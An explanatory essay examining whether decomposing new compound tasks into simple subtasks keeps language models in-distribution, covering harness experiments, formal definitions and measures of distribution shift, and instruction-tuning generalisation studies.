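# Whether Simple Subtasks Remain In-Distribution for Language Models

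## The question and the terms it needs

An input is in-distribution for a machine learning model when it comes from the same source as the model's training data, or when that data covers similar inputs well. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. People increasingly give them tasks that may never have appeared in that data, such as answering a question about ten thousand documents that nobody has gathered before. A compound task is one that requires several dependent subtasks. One popular approach to such tasks is decomposition, which means splitting the task into its subtasks and combining the answers. The argument is that the compound task may be new, but its subtasks are simple and common, so a model that only answers subtasks never has to work outside its training distribution.

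If the reasoning is sound, a developer can have a model do new kinds of work without training it on that work. Otherwise, a plan made of easy-looking steps can fail even though the model passed a test on each step.

### The argument at its strongest

*Factored Cognition*, a primer from the research non-profit Ought, describes breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks" for the sake of supervision, since people can check a process more easily when its steps are explicit. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, make a separate claim about training distributions. They conjecture that existing models could already form a system that solves out-of-distribution problems, even though each call (a separate request to a model) receives only in-distribution input.

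The most developed version comes from Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the software around a model that decides what text goes into each call and what happens to the answer. In their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, a long document stays outside the model's context, which is all the text the model can read when it generates its next token. The model writes a short program that sends pieces of the document to fresh calls. Zhang et al. call a run "locally in-distribution" when every call receives a familiar input, even if the task as a whole is new.

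The paper illustrates this with two selected runs. In the first, the model received a list of 787 trivia questions, each belonging to one of six categories, and had to say whether one category was more common than another. It sent the questions to sub-calls in batches of 20 for labeling, then counted the labels in code, using 41 sub-calls in total. In the second, the list had 6,374 questions, about eight times as many, and the model wrote essentially the same program and made 321 sub-calls. It answered correctly both times. The second list was longer than any it had trained on for this task, but the batches were still 20 questions each.

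Zhang and colleagues use "in-distribution" loosely, for prompts that a model can reasonably respond to, whether or not it trained on them. They therefore checked whether the sub-calls gave correct labels and did not trace the prompts back to training data. This is sensible for building a harness but not enough for the argument. If "in-distribution" only means "the model can do it", then the claim that models do well in-distribution is true by definition and explains nothing. To avoid this circularity, someone has to establish what the training covered before looking at the scores.

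Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, do this on paper. They model pretraining as a mixture of tasks, each with some positive probability, and consider a target task whose probability is exactly zero. An idealised predictor that works out from examples which of its known tasks it faces can never settle on the target, however many examples it sees, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. Now suppose that the target $f$ is a chain of known tasks, so that

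$$f = f_{K-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1 \circ f_0,$$

where the output of each function is the input of the next and every $f_k$ has positive probability. A system that follows the chain only ever has to recognise one known task at a time. The obstacle disappears, provided that someone supplies the chain. Tong and colleagues assume that someone does.

### Three stages of training, three kinds of data

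Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. Most of the people who wrote this text were writing for other people. Instruction tuning uses a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, and teaches the model to do what a prompt asks. Reinforcement learning post-training starts from prompts or problems. The model writes answers, and a scorer rates them, such as a set of software tests, a check on a final number or another model. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Part of the training text is therefore the model's own output, which changes as the model changes.

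A language model trained in several stages has no single training distribution. Web text contains many acrostics, while a reinforcement learning run on mathematics and code may contain none. Anyone who calls an input in-distribution has to specify the training stage and whether they are comparing the wording of the prompt, the kind of task, or the combination of tasks.

### What a training distribution guarantees

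A distribution over prompts assigns a probability to every prompt that could occur. Some prompts are common, most almost never occur, and the training set can be treated as a sample of them. Nobody can write down the probabilities for a real model. Developers have only the sample, and outsiders often can't see it.

The ordinary guarantee of learning theory is that if the training examples are independent draws from such a machine, and there are enough of them for the flexibility of the model, the model's average error on fresh draws will be close to its average error on the training examples. In the same way, a random sample of voters in one country supports an estimate for that country. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, study a variant in which the examples are in the prompt. If a task is learnable, then for any tolerated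 error $\epsilon$ and any small chance of failure $\delta$, some number of examples keeps the error within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the new question comes from the same distribution as the examples.

Their main result favours decomposition. When the examples show the intermediate steps, learning the compound task is only as hard as learning its hardest step, and some tasks that their learner could not otherwise learn become learnable. But the prompt in this setting contains worked examples of the compound task itself. The theorem therefore shows that splitting makes learning easier where the guarantee already applies, but it does not extend the guarantee to tasks without such examples.

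Elsewhere the guarantee lapses, for a simple reason. A prompt that the machine never emits contributes nothing to the average error, so training puts no direct pressure on the model's answer to it. Two models can agree on every prompt in the training distribution and disagree on everything outside. Zhang and colleagues write this down for reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the distribution of training tasks and $q$ that of the tasks in use, and let $J_q$ stand for average reward on $q$. The loss from having trained on the wrong tasks is

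$$\Delta(p,q) = J_q^{*} - J_q(\pi_p),$$

where $J_q^{*}$ is the best average reward that a model of the same kind could earn on $q$, and $\pi_p$ is the behaviour that training on $p$ produced. When $p$ and $q$ differ substantially, nothing in the mathematics stops this loss from being as large as the whole range of the reward.

That is the worst case rather than a prediction. Language models give good answers every day to prompts that nobody has written before. But because the guarantee no longer holds outside the training distribution, experiments have to settle how a model performs there. This also explains the appeal of arguing that the model never has to leave the training distribution.

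### A letter from every word

A small task is enough to test the reasoning. The task is to join the third letters of the words in "Seven tired herons crossed the frozen canal", which gives "vrroeon". It comes from *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which splits it into listing the words, picking the letter from each word and joining the letters. One prompt produces the next sub-question, and a separate prompt with its own examples is used to answer it.

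The sentence about the herons has very probably never occurred in any training set. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{28}$ sequences of seven words. Even if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves $10^{19}$ sentences. Developers have described pretraining corpora of tens of trillions of tokens, which have fewer than $10^{14}$ places where a sentence could begin. At most one in a hundred thousand of the sensible sentences can therefore have appeared, and fewer still can have appeared with a request for their third letters.

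For the subtask of picking a letter, by contrast, the same 10,000 words, at ten letters or fewer each, give at most 100,000 facts, such as "the third letter of *frozen* is *o*". A corpus could contain each of them many times, in spelling lessons, crosswords and word games. Lists of words are also common, as are examples of joining letters into a string.

This argument establishes only plausibility. Khot and colleagues do not report searching their model's training data for the sentences or the subtasks. The prompt for the listing step also has to quote the sentence, so "List the words in 'Seven tired herons crossed the frozen canal'" is as new, word for word, as the original request. Training may have covered the same kind of request with other sentences. Splitting the task gives the model an easier operation to perform on a sentence that is still new.

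### Four premises

The argument from simple subtasks to safe ground rests on four premises, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Simple subtasks are familiar.
2. Skill at single subtasks carries over to the compound task.
3. Accuracy survives many steps.
4. The person or model that does the splitting can do it reliably.

A task can be simple, meaning that it takes little work, without being familiar, meaning that training covered it well. The letter task is an example. Picking the letter at a given position is trivial for a child, but Khot and colleagues found it challenging for the version of GPT-3 they used. They had to split this step again, so that the model first wrote out the letters with their positions and then looked up the right one. Accuracy then stayed close to 100% on names of four and five words, although the prompts contained only three-word examples.

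Tong and colleagues show more directly that a badly chosen subtask can make a model perform worse. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six-digit addition and tested it on seven-digit sums. One plan used only operations the model had practised: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final aggregation. A second plan, of the same length, included intermediate seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably. The model did worse with the second plan than when it answered directly.

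A model that can do each subtask in isolation may still fail when the subtasks depend on one another. LongCoT is a benchmark of problems built from sub-problems that models can solve individually. On its easier version, LongCoT-mini, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems, the best result its creators reported. Some theory is more encouraging. *Chain of thought* refers to the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) attributes chain of thought's success on new problems to the reuse of one learned step throughout the chain. The analysis covers models that learn from visible intermediate steps, but not reinforcement learning, where current models get much of their practice at reasoning.

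Length is a separate worry, because small errors add up. In the analysis by Tong and colleagues, the bound on the final error is a sum over the $K$ steps,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\right].$$

The first term is the risk that the model misidentifies the subtask, which shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. The second is the gap between the real model and the idealised predictor, which more examples do not necessarily close. A longer plan adds terms to the sum, and one large term can dominate the total.

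The proponents say that the splitting must be in-distribution too. *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, a case study by two of them, Zhang and Khattab, suggests how much this matters. Putting GPT-5.2 inside the Recursive Language Model harness raised its LongCoT-mini score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and on computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. In most cases the model had tried brute-force code, which ran out of time. It also rarely checked whether a sub-call had solved its sub-problem correctly. Zhang and Khattab then had another AI system read the records of these runs and write tips, including a description of how the problems fit together, and the overall score rose to 65.6%. The tips came from runs on the same benchmark, so this last score is probably too high, but the improvement still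 suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the model divided the work.

The harness paper by Zhang and colleagues ties the splitting and the subtasks together in one inequality. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, then average reward on the new tasks satisfies

$$J_q \ge R_{\max} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}} - R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_H - \varepsilon_L.$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the shortfall that remained on the training tasks, $\varepsilon_H$ measures how much the model's way of splitting tasks differs between the training tasks and the new ones, and $\varepsilon_L$ measures how much the results of carrying out the split differ. The new tasks need not resemble the training tasks, but both differences have to be small.

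A model can split a task in a familiar way and still fail if it carries out the split badly. Using a different harness, a coding agent called Pi, the model faced the same jump from 787 trivia questions to 6,374. Its main line of work on the long list closely matched a run from training (similarity 0.92 out of 1 by word counts), but the training run had earned full marks and the run on the long list earned zero. The authors attribute Pi's trouble with such tasks to habits that work only on short inputs, such as having sub-calls read a fixed portion of the data or writing out long intermediate lists by hand.

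## How distribution shift is defined when the input is an instruction

Pi's failed run on the long trivia list resembled a training run in its word counts but differed in the length of the list. Whether that run, or any subtask, counts as familiar depends on which features are compared.

Statisticians start by writing the training data as a probability distribution. An example for a model that follows instructions has an instruction $i$, such as "Translate into French", an input $x$, such as a recipe, and a response $y$. The probability of all three together splits into two factors:

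$$p(i, x, y) = p(i, x)\; p(y \mid i, x).$$

A distribution shift is a change between training and use in either how often each request occurs or which responses go with it.

Under covariate shift, requests change in frequency or kind, but the right response to each one stays the same. For example, a model trained on requests to summarize news articles might be asked to summarize court judgments. A good summary of any particular judgment would be the same as before, but the model has not been trained to summarize judgments.

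Under concept shift, the right response to the same request changes. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" has a different answer after a change of government. The shift can also come from a change of subject. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

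Label shift is a change in how often each response is correct, while the inputs that go with each response stay the same. For example, a model might sort customer messages into urgent and not urgent. Half of its training messages were urgent, but in use only one in fifty is. Urgent messages read the same as before, but a borderline message is now much less likely to be urgent, so the model will probably mark too many messages as urgent. The idea suits tasks with a short list of possible answers but helps little with essays or computer programs. Hupkes and colleagues, however, use "label shift" to mean concept shift.

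Including the instruction in the input changes which kind of distribution shift a new task represents. If a model receives only a sentence, moving from judging sentiment to detecting toxicity is a concept shift, because an insult is labeled negative for sentiment but positive for toxicity. If the request also names the task, the inputs differ, so the labels no longer conflict. Hupkes and colleagues note that prompting converts a change of task into another kind of shift, which a model can handle without further training. This looks promising for decomposition, since a plan made of new requests would involve only covariate shift.

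If a request has probability zero in training, the training distribution does not define the conditional distribution of responses to it. The claim that the right response "stays the same" then needs a standard from outside the data, such as what a competent person would answer. That standard is clear when the request is for the third letter of a word, but for "make this more engaging" there may be no standard beyond the examples that annotators wrote.

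### Familiar relative to which data

Each stage of training has its own reference set, and the shift between two stages can be large. On a web page, the question "What is the capital of France?" may be followed by another quiz question, while in instruction data it is followed by the answer. This is a concept shift within the training of one model. Reinforcement learning has no fixed responses, so the distribution of responses given an instruction depends on what the scorer rewards.

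COGS, a dataset that tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical formulas, shows how much the choice of reference set matters. In one part of the test, the training sentences attach phrases such as "on the plate" only to the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", while the test sentences attach them to the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reviews several studies in which small models trained only on such datasets did badly on new structures of this kind. It also cites Jabbar and colleagues (2025), who found that pretrained language models had no trouble with this test. Ordinary English has plenty of subjects like "the pizza in the oven", so the structure is almost certainly in-distribution relative to a pretraining corpus, even though it is out-of-distribution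 relative to the COGS training set.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that there will always be tasks a model has not encountered. They are responding to the view that training data could be made so varied that nothing falls outside it.

### Familiar at which level

Whether the request for the third letters of the sentence about herons is in-distribution depends on the level considered. Its wording is very probably new, but its length is ordinary, and so is its format, a plain English request with a quoted sentence. The combination of picking a letter from every word and joining the results is presumably rarer than either operation alone.

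Almost every prompt longer than a few words is new if judged by exact wording, so new wording alone cannot explain why a model fails on some prompts and succeeds on others. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that keeping the exact test questions out of the training data is no longer enough to make a benchmark a test of generalisation, because language models respond correctly to entirely new phrasings and to misspelled queries.

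In online discussions of AI safety, some people have doubted whether "out-of-distribution" means anything for a language model. A photograph of a cat is clearly out-of-distribution for an image classifier trained on dog breeds. But a language model has trained on nearly every token in its vocabulary, and it will answer sensibly when someone makes up a word, defines it and asks a question about it. This is a good objection to defining the term by strings of text, but it has less force at other levels. For instance, seven-digit sums were clearly new to the model that Tong and colleagues had trained on six-digit sums.

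Defining an out-of-distribution input as "improbable" rather than "never seen" does not help much, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a long text is therefore improbable whatever it contains. If each token of an ordinary email has a probability of about one in ten, a 200-token email has a probability of about $10^{-200}$. Ten tokens of gibberish, at one in 100,000 each, have a probability of $10^{-50}$, so by this measure the gibberish is far more typical than the email.

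shash42 suggests treating "out of distribution" as a matter of degree, which requires some way to measure distance. Goddard and colleagues have one because their tasks are so simple. Each task is a linear function, given by a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the model must infer the function from examples in its prompt. The distance between two tasks is the angle between their directions. The researchers trained small models on all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed axis and then tested them on the rest. With a narrow range, performance fell off outside it. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, out of a possible 180, the models did well in every direction, including those that training had left out. Nobody has an agreed angle between "summarise this contract" and "list the parties to this contract".

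### Why "different" is not a definition

*Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a typical formal definition, in which new data is out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They worry that the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution" leads people to think they have made progress on such data in general, when the progress holds only in limited cases.

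One difficulty is that almost any two real datasets differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes distribution shifts as the norm, with examples such as medical images from different hospitals and speech in different accents. If 30% of training requests were about code and 31% of users' requests are, the distribution has changed, even though every request may be of a common kind. The definition also compares whole datasets, so it can't be used to classify a single prompt as in-distribution, and the argument for decomposition is about single prompts.

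Statistical tests do not remove the difficulty. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* describe the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which judges whether two samples came from the same distribution. It works only for one-dimensional data, so one must first reduce each prompt to a number, such as its length, which already requires choosing a level. With enough prompts, the test will also detect differences too small to affect any answer.

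Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For instructions, a transformed distribution could naturally be read as training prompts with typing errors added, and a related distribution as requests from another company's customers. A complement distribution would contain what the training data left out, such as every language but English, and a synthetic distribution would contain prompts that a researcher generated by rule. On this reading, a model's success with misspelled prompts is poor evidence of how it would handle a language absent from its training data.

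Hupkes and colleagues propose a more detailed classification, known as the GenBench taxonomy, and used it to sort 619 experiments from 449 papers. It has five axes:

| Axis | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why researchers run the test | Practical use, comparison with humans, whether the model learned the intended task, fairness |
| Type of generalisation | What the model should cope with | New combinations, structures, tasks, languages or domains; misleading patterns in the data |
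| Type of shift | Which factor of the distribution changes | Covariate, label (that is, concept), full, multiple, assumed |
| Source of shift | Where the difference comes from | Natural differences, unusual splits of natural data, partly or fully generated data |
| Locus of shift | Which stages the difference lies between | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and later training, pretraining and test |

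"Full" means that both factors change at once. "Assumed" covers studies that claim a shift without verifying it or grounding it in earlier work. Often the shift cannot be verified. For example, BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes tests of generalisation, but the training data of the models it tested was not public. The assumption that a simple subtask is familiar usually has the same weakness, except that it assumes there is no shift.

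### Measuring parts and combinations separately

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generation, precisely defines the kind of shift that matters for decomposition. A combination is "compositionally out-of-distribution" if it never occurred in training but each of its parts did, in the same position. It is "positionally out-of-distribution" if some part never occurred in its position but training contained the same parts in another order. For example, if training contains only the pairs AB and CD, then AD is compositionally out-of-distribution and BA is positionally out-of-distribution.

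This classifies each combination as a yes or a no, whereas *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) gives a measure of degree. The paper calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The names, verbs and question patterns are all familiar atoms, but the compound is new.

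To compare two distributions $P$ (training) and $Q$ (test), they use the Chernoff coefficient, which is a measure of overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the frequencies of item $k$ in the two sets. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Atom divergence and compound divergence subtract the overlap from 1:

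$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}).$$

Keysers and colleagues use an exponent of 0.5 for atoms, which weights training and test frequencies equally, because atoms should be as similar as possible in both. For compounds they use 0.1, which gives a compound's training frequency much less influence as long as it is not zero. They chose 0.1 because they care more about whether a compound occurred in training than about whether its training and test frequencies match. The zero-probability task in Tong and colleagues' analysis reflects the same concern.

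Let A be "Translate into French", C be "Summarise in one sentence", B a recipe and D a contract. The model trains equally on AB and CD, translating recipes and summarising contracts, and the test consists equally of AD and CB. Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so

$$C_{0.5} = 4 \times \left(\tfrac14\right)^{0.5}\left(\tfrac14\right)^{0.5} = 1, \qquad D_A = 0.$$

The two sets have identical parts but no pair in common. Every term of the sum for compounds therefore has a factor of zero, so $C_{0.1} = 0$ and $D_C = 1$.

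Now add a little of the test material, so that AD and CB each make up 1% of training and AB and CD each make up 49%. The atom frequencies stay equal, but the overlap of compounds becomes

$$C_{0.1} = 2 \times 0.01^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.68,$$

and compound divergence drops from 1 to 0.32. With an exponent of 0.5 it would have dropped only to 0.86.

Keysers and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, CFQ, which pairs each of 239,357 English questions with a matching database query. The atoms are the rules that generated the question and its query. The compounds are groups of connected rules, and a compound counts for less if it nearly always appears inside a larger one. A random split into training and test sets had zero atom divergence and zero compound divergence, while the hardest splits had an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. The three kinds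 of neural network they tested became markedly less accurate as compound divergence rose.

They also split the questions so that no query pattern in the test set had occurred in training. This test set was entirely new at the level of whole patterns, yet its compound divergence was just 0.008, presumably because the new patterns were made of smaller combinations that had occurred in training.

CFQ has a definite list of atoms because its creators wrote the rules. For other data, someone has to choose the atoms. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) used the 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes that annotators had assigned to a dataset. Free-form instructions have no standard list, so whether a test contains an unseen atom depends on how atoms are defined. The test above contains one if "translate a contract" counts as a single atom, but almost no English text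 would if atoms were single letters.

People also disagree about when a model counts as having seen the parts of an input. Moisio and colleagues discuss a standard from Geiger and colleagues (2019), under which a test may give an operation a new argument only if arguments of the same logical form appeared with it in training. By this standard, "The pizza in the oven burned" is not a fair test for a model trained on COGS, because no subject of that form appeared in training. Moisio and colleagues find the standard too strict and consider the sentence a reasonable test.

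Moisio and colleagues also question whether compound divergence explains difficulty. They propose type diversity instead, which is the number of different ways the training data builds phrases of a given type. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built the same way, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. In experiments with variants of COGS and a simpler dataset called SCAN, models generalised better when type diversity was higher, which Moisio and colleagues see as contradicting the earlier link between compound divergence and failure. If they are right, a model could generalise better from one training set than from another that is equally far from the test set. The models in this dispute are mostly small and trained on artificial data, so it is unclear how well either measure would work for large pretrained models.

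The divergences are also computed from either the inputs alone or the outputs alone. If only the inputs are used, the divergence stays the same when the correct response to a given request changes.

### A distance with an error bound

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use a distance that requires no list of atoms, and they connect it to the error a model will make. Their experiments, in which they trained models from scratch, concern how well skill at single steps carries over. The definition uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. For a list of separate items it is

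$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. An item here is a problem together with its full solution, including the intermediate steps.

Suppose that the loss, the penalty for a bad answer, always lies between 0 and $B$, and that the model trained on $n$ independent examples. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

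$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss in use and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the training examples. The middle term accounts for the added loss from the shift, and the last term allows for a training sample that happens to be unrepresentative.

Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals $B$. Since the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, the bound then gives no information. The pairs from the translation example show how early this happens. The test is again half AD and half CB:

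| Training set | Compound divergence | Total variation | Highest ratio of test to training frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD, 50% each | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| AB and CD, 49% each; AD and CB, 1% each | 0.32 | 0.98 | 50 |
| All four pairs, 25% each | 0.07 | 0.50 | 2 |

In the last row, the model has trained on every pair in the test, and those pairs make up half of its training examples, yet the bound is already vacuous. The final column leads to a better guarantee. If no pair is more than twice as frequent in the test as in training, and the examples of each pair are otherwise the same, the average loss on the test is at most double the average loss on the training distribution. An error rate of 1% in training could then rise to at most 2%. In the second row it could rise to 50%, and in the first row the only limit is $B$.

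The factor of 2 in the theorem is also unnecessary. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a share $\Delta$ of the probability, and each unit moved raises the expected loss by at most $B$, even if it goes from an example with no loss to one with the highest loss. Replacing $2B\Delta$ with $B\Delta$ keeps the bound informative at larger distances, but it is still uninformative at a distance of 1. The distance is 1 whenever the test consists entirely of combinations or lengths absent from training, which is the situation decomposition is meant to handle.

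A total variation distance of 1 between the training and test tasks does not predict failure either. Goddard and colleagues tested models on directions outside the training range, so the distance was 1 whether that range was narrow or wide. Models trained on a wide range did well on these directions, while models trained on a narrow range did badly.

A separate problem is that, for the last term, Zhao and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. The inequality applies to a model fixed before the sample is drawn. Here the model was trained on the same examples used to measure its loss, and the proof has no term to account for that.

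As printed, the theorem does not hold for trained models in general. For example, a lookup table that memorises 10,000 training examples and answers everything else wrongly has zero training loss. If use matches training exactly, so that $\Delta = 0$, and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem bounds the average loss by about $0.012B$. But if the possible inputs are so varied that repeats are rare, the true average is close to $B$. Familiar repairs include measuring the loss on examples held out from training or adding a term that grows with the flexibility of the model.

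Since nobody can calculate $\Delta$ for a real model, Zhao and colleagues also propose separate measures for task, length and format. The task measure is a weighted count of new things,

$$\mathcal{T} = \alpha a + \beta f + \gamma c,$$

where $a$ is the number of symbols that never occurred in their position during training, $f$ is the number of operations that never occurred, and $c$ is 1 if the whole sequence of operations is new and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive. This expresses neatly what splitting a task can do. Giving each operation its own call brings $c$ down to 0, provided that training included the operation alone. It does nothing about $a$, because a strange input remains strange when the model receives it one operation at a time.

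Shift in format is measured by comparing numerical representations of the prompt and the most similar training prompt. Shift in length is calculated from the extra error expected at the new length, using a curve whose width has to be fitted to results. The length measure is less useful because it is derived from the error and so cannot explain it.

### What a testable claim has to specify

A testable claim that a subtask is in-distribution has to specify a measure, as well as the training data and the level of comparison. For the long trivia list, such a claim might be that the sub-calls were in-distribution in length relative to the reinforcement learning runs on this task, because none contained more questions than the sub-calls in training. Someone with the training records could check this without looking at the answers. It would not establish whether the wording of the questions was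 familiar, or whether the pretraining corpus contained anything like sorting questions into those six categories. By contrast, "labeling a question is simple, so it is in-distribution" specifies no data, level or measure, so no one could check it against any record.

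## How instruction-tuned models do on instructions unlike their training data

### Holding out whole types of task

Early experiments on unfamiliar instructions tested models on types of task left out of their tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) started with a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters and 62 public datasets, sorted into twelve clusters such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. For each cluster they tested, they tuned a copy of the model only on other clusters, so the copy tested on translation was not tuned on the translation cluster. They called the tuned model FLAN.

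Some earlier researchers counted a task as unseen if its own dataset was missing from the training data. Wei and colleagues required the whole cluster of similar tasks to be missing. When they tested whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they also removed paraphrase datasets, because the two skills are so close. They concede that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective.

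FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when prompts contained no worked examples. Scores on held-out task clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters to the tuning data, and the gains had not levelled off at seven clusters. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

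*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar experiment with the model T0. On every dataset from four held-out tasks, T0 did better than the same model without the multitask training. It also matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0's training data included film reviews and news summaries but not, for example, MathQA's mathematics problems, according to the lists in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022). Super-NaturalInstructions, released in 2022, extended the held-out design to more than 1,600 tasks.

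In these experiments, "unseen" refers only to the tuning data. FLAN's pretraining corpus had 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia, and about a tenth of it was not in English. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale to 100. Translating French into English, the untuned model scored 7.2 with only a prompt and 34.7 when the prompt included five worked examples. After tuning on other task clusters, it scored 35.5 with no examples. The model could evidently translate before tuning, and tuning on other tasks made it do so on request.

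Wei and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that untuned models do poorly because a bare instruction doesn't look like pretraining text. Tuning helped much less when the model only had to finish a sentence or paragraph, a task that does look like pretraining text. FLAN beat the untuned model on just three of seven such tasks.

The researchers also looked for test examples in the pretraining data and found no evidence that overlap had substantially affected the results. That check looked only for copies of test questions, so the corpus may still have covered the same types of task. The held-out experiments therefore support the claim that a large enough model can learn to follow instructions on some types of task and then follow instructions on others. They are weak evidence that it can perform an operation that no stage of training covered.

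### Prompts from other months, users and places

The requests that people send to a deployed model don't fall into tidy clusters. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how they vary using WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in exchange for free access. They kept the opening prompts that a classifier had marked as English, about 479,000 in all, and grouped them in three ways:

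- by time, in twelve equal batches from April 2023 to May 2024
- by user group, according to when an IP address first appeared and how many prompts a day it sent
- by place, using nine cities and regions such as Tokyo, Paris and California

Seegmiller and Preum's framework, LENS, pairs training prompts from one group with test prompts from another, in 192 combinations. They tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on data matched to the test group but not on the test prompts themselves. For every combination, both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

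To measure the shift between training and test prompts, they used several scores, of which MAUVE separated the groups best. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content, and similar vectors go into the same bin. The training prompts then have a distribution $P$ over the bins and the test prompts a distribution $Q$. MAUVE compares both with every blend of the two,

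$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,Q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

and each blend gives one point on a curve:

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as the first distribution puts weight where the second has little. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve. It is 1 for identical distributions and, with the usual choice of $c = 5$, about 0.004 for distributions that share no bin. Unlike compound divergence, MAUVE doesn't require a list of atoms, but it doesn't show which features of the prompts have changed.

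Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The table gives the averages for the three kinds of split. Its last column leaves out ties.

| Split | Combinations | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied | Lost, among untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

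Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", which is the average share of comparisons that the models lost to the oracle, not a fall in accuracy. The baseline is well above zero, since two equally good models would each lose about half of the untied comparisons. In the split by time, equal models would each have lost about 41% of all comparisons, and the models with older data lost only slightly more, at 44%. A good answer can also lose to a slightly better one, so a loss does not show whether the answer was usable.

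The results for user groups and places are much more lopsided, and MAUVE scores do not explain why. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often. The choice of oracle is probably part of the reason. The oracle for month 5 was trained on a random sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its data came from the test month, and much of the rest resembled its opponent's data. The oracles for user groups and places were trained only on data from the group or place that supplied the test prompts.

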